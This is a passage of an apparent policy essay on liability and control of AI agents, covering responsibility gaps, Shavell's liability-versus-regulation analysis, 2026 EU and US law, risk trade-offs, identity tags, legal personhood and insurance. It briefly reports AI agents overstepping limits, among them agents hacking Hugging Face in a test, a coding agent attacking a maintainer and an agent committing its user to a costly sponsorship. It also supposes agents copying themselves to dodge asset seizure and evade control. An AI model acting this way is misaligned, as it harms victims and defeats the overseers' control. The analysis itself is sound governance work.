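Having two checkers can also create a gap in responsibility when something useful is blocked. If the first checker wrongly blocks a bakery's payment to its flour supplier, nobody is responsible under the guarantee test. The first checker could not have guaranteed that the payment went through, because her colleague might have blocked it. Naumov and Tao describe the same gap in the launch rule for American Minuteman missiles, which requires two officers to turn keys 12 feet apart after the President gives the order. All three are responsible if the missiles launch, but nobody is responsible if the country is under attack and the missiles are not launched, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch.

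An operator can keep both checkers and still give clients somebody to hold accountable, even if there is a responsibility gap in the game theorists' sense. The theorems concern responsibility that follows from a player's power to prevent an outcome, but a contract can make the operator refund every bad payment, whichever checker missed it.

### How much depends on the test

Real safeguards rarely guarantee anything. If the developer's filter and the deployer's list of approved suppliers would each stop only 99 per cent of forged invoices, neither party could have guaranteed that the payment would fail. Neither is then responsible under the guarantee test, even if neither took any precautions. Braham and van Hees's test still holds both responsible, because each could have lowered its chance of contributing to the loss.

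| Situation | Guarantee test | Braham and van Hees's test |
|---|---|---|
| Either safeguard is certain to work, and neither party acts | Both are responsible | Usually both |
| Either safeguard works 99 per cent of the time, and neither party acts | Neither | Usually both |
| Safety needs a patch and updates, and neither party acts | Neither | Both |
| Two friends forget to agree where to meet and go to different places | Neither | Neither |

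"Usually" is necessary because Braham and van Hees's test depends on what the players had reason to believe. Suppose the developer and the deployer were each justifiably certain that the other's safeguard would be in place and work. Neither would have expected its own safeguard to make a difference, so neither would be responsible for the loss. This is the opposite of the guarantee test's result in the first row of the table. Braham and van Hees think such cases are rare in committees. They may be more common between companies that rely on each other's safety assurances, although nobody seems to have counted them.

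The verdict also depends on which actions the assessor lists. Neither table for the payment agent includes the developer's option of not releasing it. If that option were added, the developer could always have guaranteed that no loss or break-in occurred, so it would be responsible for every one. Braham and van Hees hold that an alternative should count only if it was reasonable, but they simplify their model by assuming that all alternatives are. Whether it is reasonable to expect a developer to give up a useful agent is a moral question that the assessor can't answer from the game form.

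An AI agent creates another problem if it counts as a player. Suppose the payment agent makes the final decision and could have refused a forged invoice that nobody else could stop. The agent is then the only responsible player, so the procedure formally has no gap, but the client can't get a refund from software. In a footnote, Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, at present, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. This gives the client someone to pursue if the agent has a known owner or manufacturer, but it may also bring back diffusion of responsibility, since the two can blame each other.

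For this reason an assessor should usually list only people and organisations as players, and treat AI agents as things those players control. This choice can change the result of the guarantee test, as it does for the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, and probably none of them could have prevented the attack by staying out of it, so nobody is responsible under the test if the agents are the players. If the player is OpenAI instead, it is responsible, because it could have prevented the attack by not running the exercise.

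## When does liability reduce the risk, and when must agents be restricted directly?

A company that can prevent a harm may decide that doing so costs too much. Liability changes that calculation, because a company that expects to pay for accidents saves money by having fewer of them. Senator Josh Hawley made this argument about AI at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his prediction that liable developers would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents.

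The alternative is to restrict agents before anyone is hurt, for example by capping their transfers, requiring tests before release or banning some uses. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which pays afterwards if they fail. With a safety rule, a regulator chooses the precautions and can punish a firm that ignores them even if no accident follows.

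### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell argues that the choice between liability and direct restriction depends on who knows the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it can escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

A firm usually knows its own product better than a regulator does. Liability lets it use that knowledge to find the cheapest precaution that works, whereas a poorly informed regulator may demand one that is useless or far too expensive. With AI agents, the firm's advantage is smaller. Reed and colleagues explain that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users know what they use the models for but may never hear about the failures. Commercial secrecy keeps some of this knowledge from being shared along the supply chain. A firm may not even know what its own agents are doing. METR's president, Chris Painter, told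 senators at the September hearing that agents often work too fast for detailed human supervision, so companies use AI systems to monitor them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

Shavell thinks liability works badly on firms that can't pay for the damage they might do, like the small Texas drillers before the state made them buy insurance.

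Injurers escape lawsuits when the harm is spread thinly over many victims, appears years later or is hard to trace. An anonymous operator can escape completely, and even when the operator is known, the victim may be unable to prove her case. In negligence law the victim usually has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that neither the developer nor the user may be able to foresee which steps an agent will take. Yao's example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros. Some scholars reply that this type of failure is foreseeable even if the agent's exact steps are not. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but thinks it doesn't settle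 how to divide the fault. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised.

Liability is often cheaper to run than direct restriction, because courts and lawyers are needed only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect even firms that never harm anyone. Suppose 1,000 firms run agents, five of them cause accidents in a year, each inspection costs $20,000, and each lawsuit costs $1 million. Inspecting every firm would cost $20 million, while the five lawsuits would cost $5 million. The comparison changes if software can enforce the rule, as when a bank automatically rejects any transfer above a limit.

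Knowledge and running costs therefore tend to favour liability, and the other two factors favour safety rules. Shavell thought this explained why the law leaves most everyday accidents to the courts but regulates fire risks and pollution.

### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose a precaution costs c and reduces the yearly probability of an accident from p₀ to p₁. An accident would do harm worth H, and the firm would be held liable for it with probability q. The firm can't pay more than its wealth W, so a successful claim costs it min(H, W), the smaller of the two.

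Without the precaution, the firm expects to pay p₀ × q × min(H, W) a year. With it, the firm expects to pay c + p₁ × q × min(H, W). Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which the precaution saves the firm money or at least costs it nothing:

(p₀ − p₁) × q × min(H, W) ≥ c

For society, the precaution is worth taking if (p₀ − p₁) × H is at least c. The two conditions are the same only if the firm is certain to be held liable and can pay for all the harm.

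Suppose an accident would cost $100 million, and a $5 million precaution would cut its probability from 10 to 2 per cent. The precaution prevents expected harm of 0.08 × $100 million, or $8 million, so it is worth its cost. Whether the firm buys it depends on q and W.

| Firm's wealth (W) | Chance of being held liable (q) | q × min(H, W) | Firm's expected saving | Does it pay for the precaution? |
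|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | 100% | $100m | $8m | Yes |
| $40m | 100% | $40m | $3.2m | No |
| $200m | 50% | $50m | $4m | No |
| $80m | 80% | $64m | $5.12m | Yes |
| $80m | 75% | $60m | $4.8m | No |

The precaution pays for itself once q × min(H, W) reaches $5 million ÷ 0.08, or $62.5 million. Small differences can matter near that threshold. In the last two rows, a firm with $80 million takes the precaution if victims succeed four times in five, but not if they succeed three times in four.

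The condition uses the probabilities the firm believes. A wealthy firm that is certain to be held liable will still skip the precaution if it wrongly thinks the precaution lowers the probability only from 5 to 1 per cent, because it then expects to save just $4 million. Liability can't correct this mistake until accidents happen. The condition also leaves out the customers a firm may lose after an accident, so a well-known firm may take more care than its legal exposure alone would justify.

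So far the firm has been strictly liable, meaning that it pays for the harm even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. Taking the precaution therefore avoids the whole expected payment, so p₀ replaces p₀ − p₁ in the condition. The threshold falls to $5 million ÷ 0.1, or $50 million, and a wealthy firm with an even chance of being held liable would find the precaution barely worthwhile. Negligence can therefore work better than strict liability on a firm that may not have to pay in full. But a court has to establish which precaution was reasonable and whether the firm took it, and neither is easy for a new kind of agent.

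Some precautions make accidents less severe but no less likely. Suppose a tighter limit on an agent's permissions would halve the harm from an accident, from $100 million to $50 million. A firm with $40 million would lose everything in either case, so the limit would save it nothing. If the accident had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the limit would save victims an average of $5 million a year. Liability therefore gives firms with little money the weakest reason to limit agents' permissions, which is among the most reliable ways to control them.

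Sometimes the firm can take no precaution and can only choose whether to release the agent. A firm with $40 million and a 10 per cent chance of causing the accident expects to pay $4 million. If the release would earn it $6 million, it will go ahead, although the expected harm is $10 million. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret. Liability avoids part of this problem by giving the incentive to the firm, but it reduces the risk only if the firm can make the agent safer or is willing to withdraw it.

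### Catastrophes and anonymous operators

A precaution that removes a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion prevents expected harm of $100 million. A developer worth $50 billion would spend at most $5 million on that precaution, even if it were certain to be held liable, because it can't lose more than $50 billion. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts, nobody would be able to sue, so the probability of liability would be zero and the developer would have no legal reason to spend anything.

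The operator of MJ Rathbun, the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer, had a different reason not to worry about lawsuits. The operator stayed anonymous, so q was close to zero and the expected damages were small however large the harm. Courts can sometimes make up for a low chance of being held liable by awarding more than the harm. If half of all injurers escape liability, doubling the damages restores the incentive, provided that the injurer can afford them. But a firm can never lose more than W, so in the example above q × W must still reach $62.5 million. If only one injurer in 20 has to pay, higher damages work only on a firm worth at least $1.25 billion, and few people who run agents on a home computer have that much money.

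### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes ways to make liability address catastrophic risk. He would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which firms are strictly liable. Since nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, he would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer's system could plausibly have failed catastrophically. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems.

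Suppose the fault behind the $1 trillion risk also has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. The catastrophe adds $100 million of expected harm a year. To make the developer pay for that risk when the smaller accident happens, a court would have to add $1 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.1) to the $10 million in ordinary damages. The developer would then expect to pay $101 million a year (0.1 × $1.01 billion), which equals the expected harm from both risks. To face this incentive in full, it would need to be able to pay only $1.01 billion, rather than $1 trillion.

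This is a clever solution to the problem of W, but it works only if a smaller failure comes before the catastrophe, so that a court has a case in which to award the damages. The court also needs the probability of the catastrophe, which it can't get from past records. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the punitive damages should be $10 million instead of $1 billion. A developer could also prevent the small accidents while leaving the large risk in place, and would then pay no damages for that risk.

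American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own incidents in 2026, and very large awards might also discourage developers from doing so, although nobody has tested this.

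Compulsory insurance raises the amount that victims can collect, but its effect on how careful firms are depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose an insurer covers the firm with $40 million for the whole $100 million accident and charges a premium equal to the expected loss. If the insurer can verify the $5 million precaution, it can reduce the premium from $10 million to $2 million, and the firm will take the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays the same and the firm has no reason to take the precaution, so it would be even less careful than when it had $40 million of its own to lose. No private insurer could cover a $1 trillion catastrophe. An anonymous operator can also run an agent without cover, so enforcing the requirement would mean preventing uninsured agents from running, which is a direct restriction.

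When several parties affect the risk, dividing liability between them can leave each with too little reason to take precautions. If a court splits the $100 million equally between a developer and a deployer, each faces only $50 million. That is below the $62.5 million threshold, so neither will buy a $5 million precaution that cuts the risk by eight percentage points. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, would avoid a similar problem in collisions by making owners strictly liable and having them pay the state, so that each can face the full loss without the victim being paid twice. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022), in *Liability for robots II*, would make careless operators and victims bear the losses they cause and make manufacturers pay when nobody was careless. Manufacturers would then have a reason to make their machines safer even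 where a court could not identify a precaution they had neglected. These rules still depend on whether the liable parties can be found and can pay.

### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including cloud software, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) lists changes that raise a victim's chance of success. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, can presume that the product was defective. A manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was its own software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. Victims can also claim against an importer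 if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

The directive also affects the other part of the condition, because it removes the previous financial caps on liability, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A cap has the same effect as limited wealth, since even a rich firm ignores harm above the cap.

But the directive does not cover much of the harm that agents do. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses or for property used only for work. A bakery could not claim if its payment agent sent $500 to the wrong supplier. Someone whose agent deletes her personal emails could claim the cost of restoring them, though not from volunteers who gave the software away outside any business. The attack on Hugging Face would probably fall outside the directive, because the victim was a company and most of the activity came from an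 internal model that OpenAI had not put on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should answer for harm during testing.

National laws may also be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted the necessary legislation and ten other countries had published drafts. A directive binds governments rather than private companies, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its older law.

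In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI under national fault rules. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that one Green member wants them to cover testing and development. The centre-right member who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act replied that the Act was already a full rulebook. The Commission has not revived the proposal.

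#### The United States

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system acted autonomously. This raises q, but the victim must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or someone else's fault.

Federal hacking law has a larger gap because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was hacking. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent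 that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

In a case like Hugging Face, the developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing them on hacking. The dispute would be over whether its containment counted as a reasonable safeguard. The bill also provides for criminal penalties, and Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of AI companies. Prison could deter an executive even when the company can't pay for the harm, so it is one of the few proposals not limited by W. The bill would also allow direct restriction, by letting state and federal attorneys general ask a court to block a developer or operator from hacking.

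The bill was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The same is true of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

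Two lawsuits against OpenAI may test the existing law sooner. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is suing under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general is suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without approved safeguards. Dickinson Wright described both cases in November, before any ruling on liability.

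#### Contracts and the Air Canada case

Companies can also shift liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses caused by their own AI agents.

Such terms do little damage if the customer can control the agent, understands the risk and can pay, because it will then take precautions itself or demand a lower price. They do more damage when only the developer can fix the fault. If they shift a $100 million loss from a developer worth $10 billion to a deployer worth $40 million, the deployer can lose only $40 million and will ignore the other $60 million. The terms bind only those who agreed to them, so an injured stranger can still sue the developer. Under the EU directive,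 a manufacturer also can't use its contracts to avoid liability to an injured consumer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case over a discount that a chatbot had offered, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, though the law firm Dickinson Wright expects American courts to agree with it. The case shows that a company can't easily avoid liability by blaming its software. But few customers would go to a tribunal over so small a sum, so companies remain unlikely to have to pay for such errors.

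| Rule or practice | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the condition for care |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December; some national laws may be late | Raises q and removes caps on payment, but only for some harms to individuals |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Raises q by removing one defence |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed | Would raise q for hacking and add penalties that do not depend on W |
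| Terms that make customers responsible | In use | Lower the developer's q and may move the loss to a party with a smaller W |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Decided in 2024; not binding on other courts | Supports a higher q when a firm blames its software |

Most of these rules change q, and none requires a developer or operator to hold enough money or insurance to pay for the harm its agents could do.

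### When one can replace the other

Liability can replace direct limits when a known firm understands the risk, can pay for the worst plausible loss and is likely to be held liable. An insured operator whose payment agent might lose $10,000 of a client's money comes close to meeting these conditions if claims usually succeed. A regulator who also prescribed the agent's permissions would add costs and might forbid useful work.

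Direct limits can replace liability in preventing harm when the regulator knows a safe limit and can enforce it automatically. If a bank blocks every transfer above $500 by an agent, the threat of a lawsuit adds little protection, since suing would often cost more than the loss. But the limit doesn't reimburse a client who loses $500 in a transfer it allows.

Many firms fall between these two cases, and for them combining liability with rules can work better than either alone. Suppose the firm with $40 million is certain to be held liable for the $100 million accident. A basic precaution that every regulator knows about costs $3 million and cuts the probability from 10 to 4 per cent. A second, which only the firm knows about, costs $500,000 and cuts it from 4 to 2 per cent. Under liability alone, the firm would not take the basic precaution, because doing so would reduce its expected liability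 by only 0.06 × $40 million, or $2.4 million. If a rule requires that precaution, liability then gives the firm a reason to add the second, which reduces its expected liability by $800,000. The rule alone would have left the probability at 4 per cent.

The firm adds the second precaution only if it remains liable after obeying the rule. For this reason, Shavell argued that compliance with regulation should not automatically excuse a firm from liability. The same problem is the main weakness in the claim that the AI Act makes liability rules unnecessary. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes how the EU has moved from reforming liability to requiring compliance in advance. However, regulators will not know every useful precaution for systems that change this quickly.

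Regulators must rely mainly on direct limits to reduce the risk of catastrophes that no firm could pay for. These limits must prevent the harmful act rather than just threaten a fine, because a fine, like damages, depends on finding an offender who can pay. An anonymous operator can ignore both, but a regulator can still reach the developer that releases the model, the company that hosts it or the bank that moves its money.

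American lawmakers are considering several measures of this kind. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes a draft Anthropic bill that would let the government block a model, with a judge's approval, if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

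A fixed threshold like Anthropic's $1 billion identifies very large harms, but liability can fail well below it. If a start-up with $40 million has agents that could do $100 million of damage, its victims could be left with $60 million in uncompensated losses even if they won in court. A regulator could require such a firm to carry enough insurance to cover the damage, or restrict the agents' permissions until the firm could pay for the worst damage they could do.

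## Which measures reduce one harm and increase the other?

A measure that improves accountability may weaken control, and vice versa. For example, compulsory insurance pays victims but can leave the operator with less reason to take care. Risk analysts have studied such side effects for decades, mostly in medicine and environmental regulation, and their method also suits AI agents.

### Risk trade-off analysis

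Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, use case studies to argue that American efforts to protect health and the environment keep creating new risks. They define the target risk as the one a regulator mainly wants to reduce, and a countervailing risk as the chance of a bad outcome that results from the attempt to reduce it (definitions quoted in Rascoff and Revesz, 2002, *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*).

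*Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) describes a case from England. After the "mad cow" scandal, regulators feared that reusing instruments for tonsil removal might spread the human form of the disease. They switched to single-use instruments, which led to several hundred cases of excess bleeding and one death, and reversed the decision in less than a year. Infection was the target risk, and bleeding was the countervailing risk.

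Graham and Wiener sort trade-offs by whether the risk a measure increases is of the same type as the risk it is meant to reduce, and whether both risks affect the same people.

| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset: airbags save many drivers and kill a few. | Risk substitution: single-use instruments protect patients from infection but make some of them bleed. |
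| Different people | Risk transfer: passenger airbags save adults but kill some children. | Risk transformation: cleaning up a toxic site protects its neighbours but injures some of the workers. |

*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) reports that by 1997, driver-side airbags in the United States had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both types saved more people than they killed, but passenger-side airbags also moved a risk onto children, and somebody had to decide whether that was fair.

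Rascoff and Revesz object that the method looks only for harmful side effects. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, reduced air pollution and also prevented deaths from accidents and suicides involving exhaust fumes. Lofstedt and Schlag discuss other critics, who doubt that some of the best-known trade-offs, such as an increase in road deaths after a ban on asbestos brake linings, ever happened. Graham and Wiener dispute this. Wiener says he lists such cases to show how common trade-offs are, and that each one needs its own empirical study. An assessor should therefore look for helpful side effects as well as harmful ones, and ask for evidence of both.

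Lofstedt and Schlag blame specialisation for many overlooked trade-offs, since regulators concentrate on the risk they are dealing with. A firm whose engineers set an agent's permissions and whose lawyers handle its liability could easily make the same mistake.

### A person who approves every action

Requiring an employee to approve everything an agent does can improve both control and accountability, but only if she has enough time and knowledge to judge what she is approving.

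Checking fewer of an agent's actions can stop more harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a payment agent proposes 2,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. An employee who checks them all in a seven-hour shift has less than 13 seconds for each, and she might catch two of the harmful ones. If the agent handled routine payments itself and sent her only the riskiest 100 actions, she would have about four minutes for each. If those 100 included eight of the harmful actions and she caught 90 per cent of those eight, she would stop about seven.

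Supervisors' knowledge is harder to preserve. Busby and Sedmak (2011) point out in *Practices and problems in the management of risk redistributions* that automation removes human slips but leaves supervisors with less of the experience they need, while failures become more complex. For example, a bookkeeper who has only ever clicked "approve" may not spot an odd invoice that her predecessor, who paid suppliers herself, would have recognised.

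People also tend to trust automated advice too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flying task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them, these participants missed more problems than people without it, and they often followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were also misled, but less often, with accuracy falling from about 82 to 46 per cent.

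In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human supervisor can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits this description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not blameless. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation.

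Having the employee approve every action can be what Graham and Wiener call a risk transformation. Clients get a little more protection from bad payments, but the employee takes on a risk of unfair blame. Accountability can also suffer if the firm dismisses her and never repairs the agent.

Approval works better when the firm requires it only for actions that need it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* proposes choosing these actions by DeBardeleben's four considerations: how much harm an action could do, how uncertain its effects are, how easily someone could undo it, and how likely the organisation is to notice a failure. DeBardeleben also argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it, so the employee should see the invoice itself and not just the agent's summary. Since adding reviewers may make each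 one less careful, the operator should remain liable no matter who approved the action.

### Identity tags

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock and his colleagues for digital "dog tags", which would be standard records of an agent's owner, identity, permissions, capabilities and authority. A stranger defamed by an agent could use its tag to find out whom to sue.

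Identifying an agent's owner does not make the agent behave well. New York City's chatbot MyCity told business owners they could take a share of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. People knew the chatbot belonged to the city, but the city never had to defend the advice in court. A tag identifying an agent's owner improves control only if something checks it before the agent acts. For instance, a bank could refuse any payment above the limit recorded in the tag, or a registrar could cancel the tag of an agent that had caused harm.

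Tags can also be false. Hu and Fangting imagine a blockchain rule that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir, then look for ways to defeat it. A thief could bribe the people who certify deaths to declare a living owner dead, then take over her agents. An agent could hire people to pass biometric checks for it and register a fictitious human as its owner. The designers respond with more certifiers, waiting periods and identity checks, but each addition brings back an institution that the blockchain's founders wanted to avoid. Each addition also makes a forged identity more valuable, because a verified person can do more.

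This thought experiment doesn't show how common forgery would be. But even a low rate could matter, because people planning an attack have the most reason to forge a tag. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 agents carry false tags, and those 1,000 agents commit half of all serious attacks. Investigators using the register would identify the wrong person, or nobody, in half of the serious cases, even though the register was accurate for 99 per cent of agents.

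Tags would take away some of honest users' privacy. A woman who sent an agent to look for a refuge from a violent husband would reveal her name to every website the agent visited. Personal details collected to verify identity can also be stolen. In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular online services in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down the following year.

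A tag could instead work like a car's number plate, where everyone can see the number but only authorised people can look up the owner. The number would have to change from one website to the next, or companies could still track an agent across the internet. This design hides users from most companies and strangers, but not from the registrar or from a government that can compel the registrar to open its files. Victims would also wait longer to learn the owner's name. That delay seems acceptable for an agent that only reads websites, but a bank has good reason to insist on knowing at once who owns an agent that can move large sums.

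### Legal personality for agents

If an agent has no owner, its tag cannot name one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that courts could make such an agent the defendant, as they do with ships. It treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so an agent could hold money and be liable for damage without being able to vote.

The money could work like the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A modern agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could do business, and a court could cancel its registration if the agent caused harm. Other agents and companies that supply AI models would then refuse to deal with it.

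A fund of this kind helps some victims and hurts others. Suppose an agent with $2,000 loses $10,000 of a client's money. If the agent has no owner, the client can recover $2,000 instead of nothing. If a solvent company owns it, she could otherwise have sued the company for the full amount, so a cap on its liability would cost her up to $8,000. In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warn that people could use artificial legal persons to escape their own liability. Weinstock would treat untraceable agents rather like corporations, and Harvard Magazine notes that corporate law also shields owners, shareholders and employees from some liability. Lawmakers could limit the damage by reserving this legal status for agents whose owners can't be found, but that would give owners a reason to make themselves untraceable.

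Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), aim instead to give future AI systems with goals of their own a reason to live peacefully with people. They compare the present situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. An AI system that could own property and enforce contracts would gain from trading with people, and it would lose those gains if it attacked them. It would also have property that a court could take away.

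Suppose such an agent has $500 and could steal $400. If a court is 90 per cent likely to seize the $500, the agent's expected loss is $450, which is more than it would gain from the theft. But if it can copy itself and move its money to the copy first, the court will find an empty account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* acknowledges this problem and compares the copies to "phoenix companies", which people set up to avoid the debts of an earlier company. The paper's remedies include identities that an agent can't discard and a large deposit tied to each one.

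DeBardeleben warns against giving agents something to lose. He thinks penalties would deter agents safely only if people could impose them reliably without creating new reasons to evade control, which he considers a demanding condition. He also observes that most current systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. For now, then, taking a payment agent's money could compensate a client but would not deter the agent. Hu and Fangting add that legal personhood would formally recognize an agent's independence from its owner rather than prevent it.

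There is little direct evidence for or against giving AI agents legal personality. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not propose such a law. Ships and corporations are imperfect precedents, because people own them and lose money when a court seizes their assets. The argument for legal personality is strongest where an agent has money but no owner, since its victims would otherwise get nothing. Legal personality is still speculative as a way to control agents and could make control worse.

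### Insurance pools and compensation funds

Victims of an ownerless agent could also claim from a fund, which would not need to identify a culprit before paying them. Weinstock proposes industry-funded insurance pools, government compensation funds, or some form of shared liability.

The effect on control depends on how the fund collects its money. Suppose 100 similar firms share its costs equally, and each could spend $5 million on a precaution that prevents $8 million of expected harm a year. A firm that paid for all its own accidents would save $3 million by taking the precaution. In the pool, the precaution lowers the firm's contribution by only $80,000, because the other 99 firms get the rest of the benefit. If every firm reasons this way, none takes the precaution, and each contributes $8 million more than it would if they had all spent the $5 million.

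Premiums based on risk can restore the incentive to take care. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurers can also encourage care by setting conditions for cover and excluding some losses. It cites cyber insurance, a young market that has nonetheless improved how risk is analysed and priced. It also says AI insurance will need further legal and scientific advances.

Petrol stations provide good evidence on risk-based premiums. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines leaks from underground fuel tanks after Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for clean-ups. Station owners then had to buy private insurance priced according to risk, and leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. The improvement among small Texas drillers after the state made them buy insurance is consistent with this. But insurers may find it harder to price the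 risk from AI agents, because an agent's safety record may soon go out of date, whereas an inspector can check a tank's age and construction.

A fund that compensates victims of anonymous operators can't charge those operators, but it could charge the companies that host the models. Higher fees for hosts with many claims against untraced operators would give them a reason to identify suspicious customers. Hosts would pass some of the cost on to honest customers, and might also monitor them more closely. The fund should also investigate the claims it pays. Otherwise victims won't learn what went wrong, and the same fault may harm someone else.

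### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights closed and runs the model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for every user at once, but a developer that publishes the weights can't recall the copies. If 10,000 operators are running a model with a dangerous flaw and 90 per cent of them install the correction, 1,000 will still be running the flawed version, including any who want to exploit the flaw.

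Publishing a model therefore weakens control over what people do with it, but the effect on accountability is mixed. Harvard Magazine explains that responsibility becomes diffuse when thousands of developers copy and modify a model. The creator could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness, and a business that uses a copy in its own name remains accountable to its customers. Independent researchers can also examine an open model after an accident without asking the developer's permission, so a victim may get a better explanation of what went wrong even if she can't find the operator.

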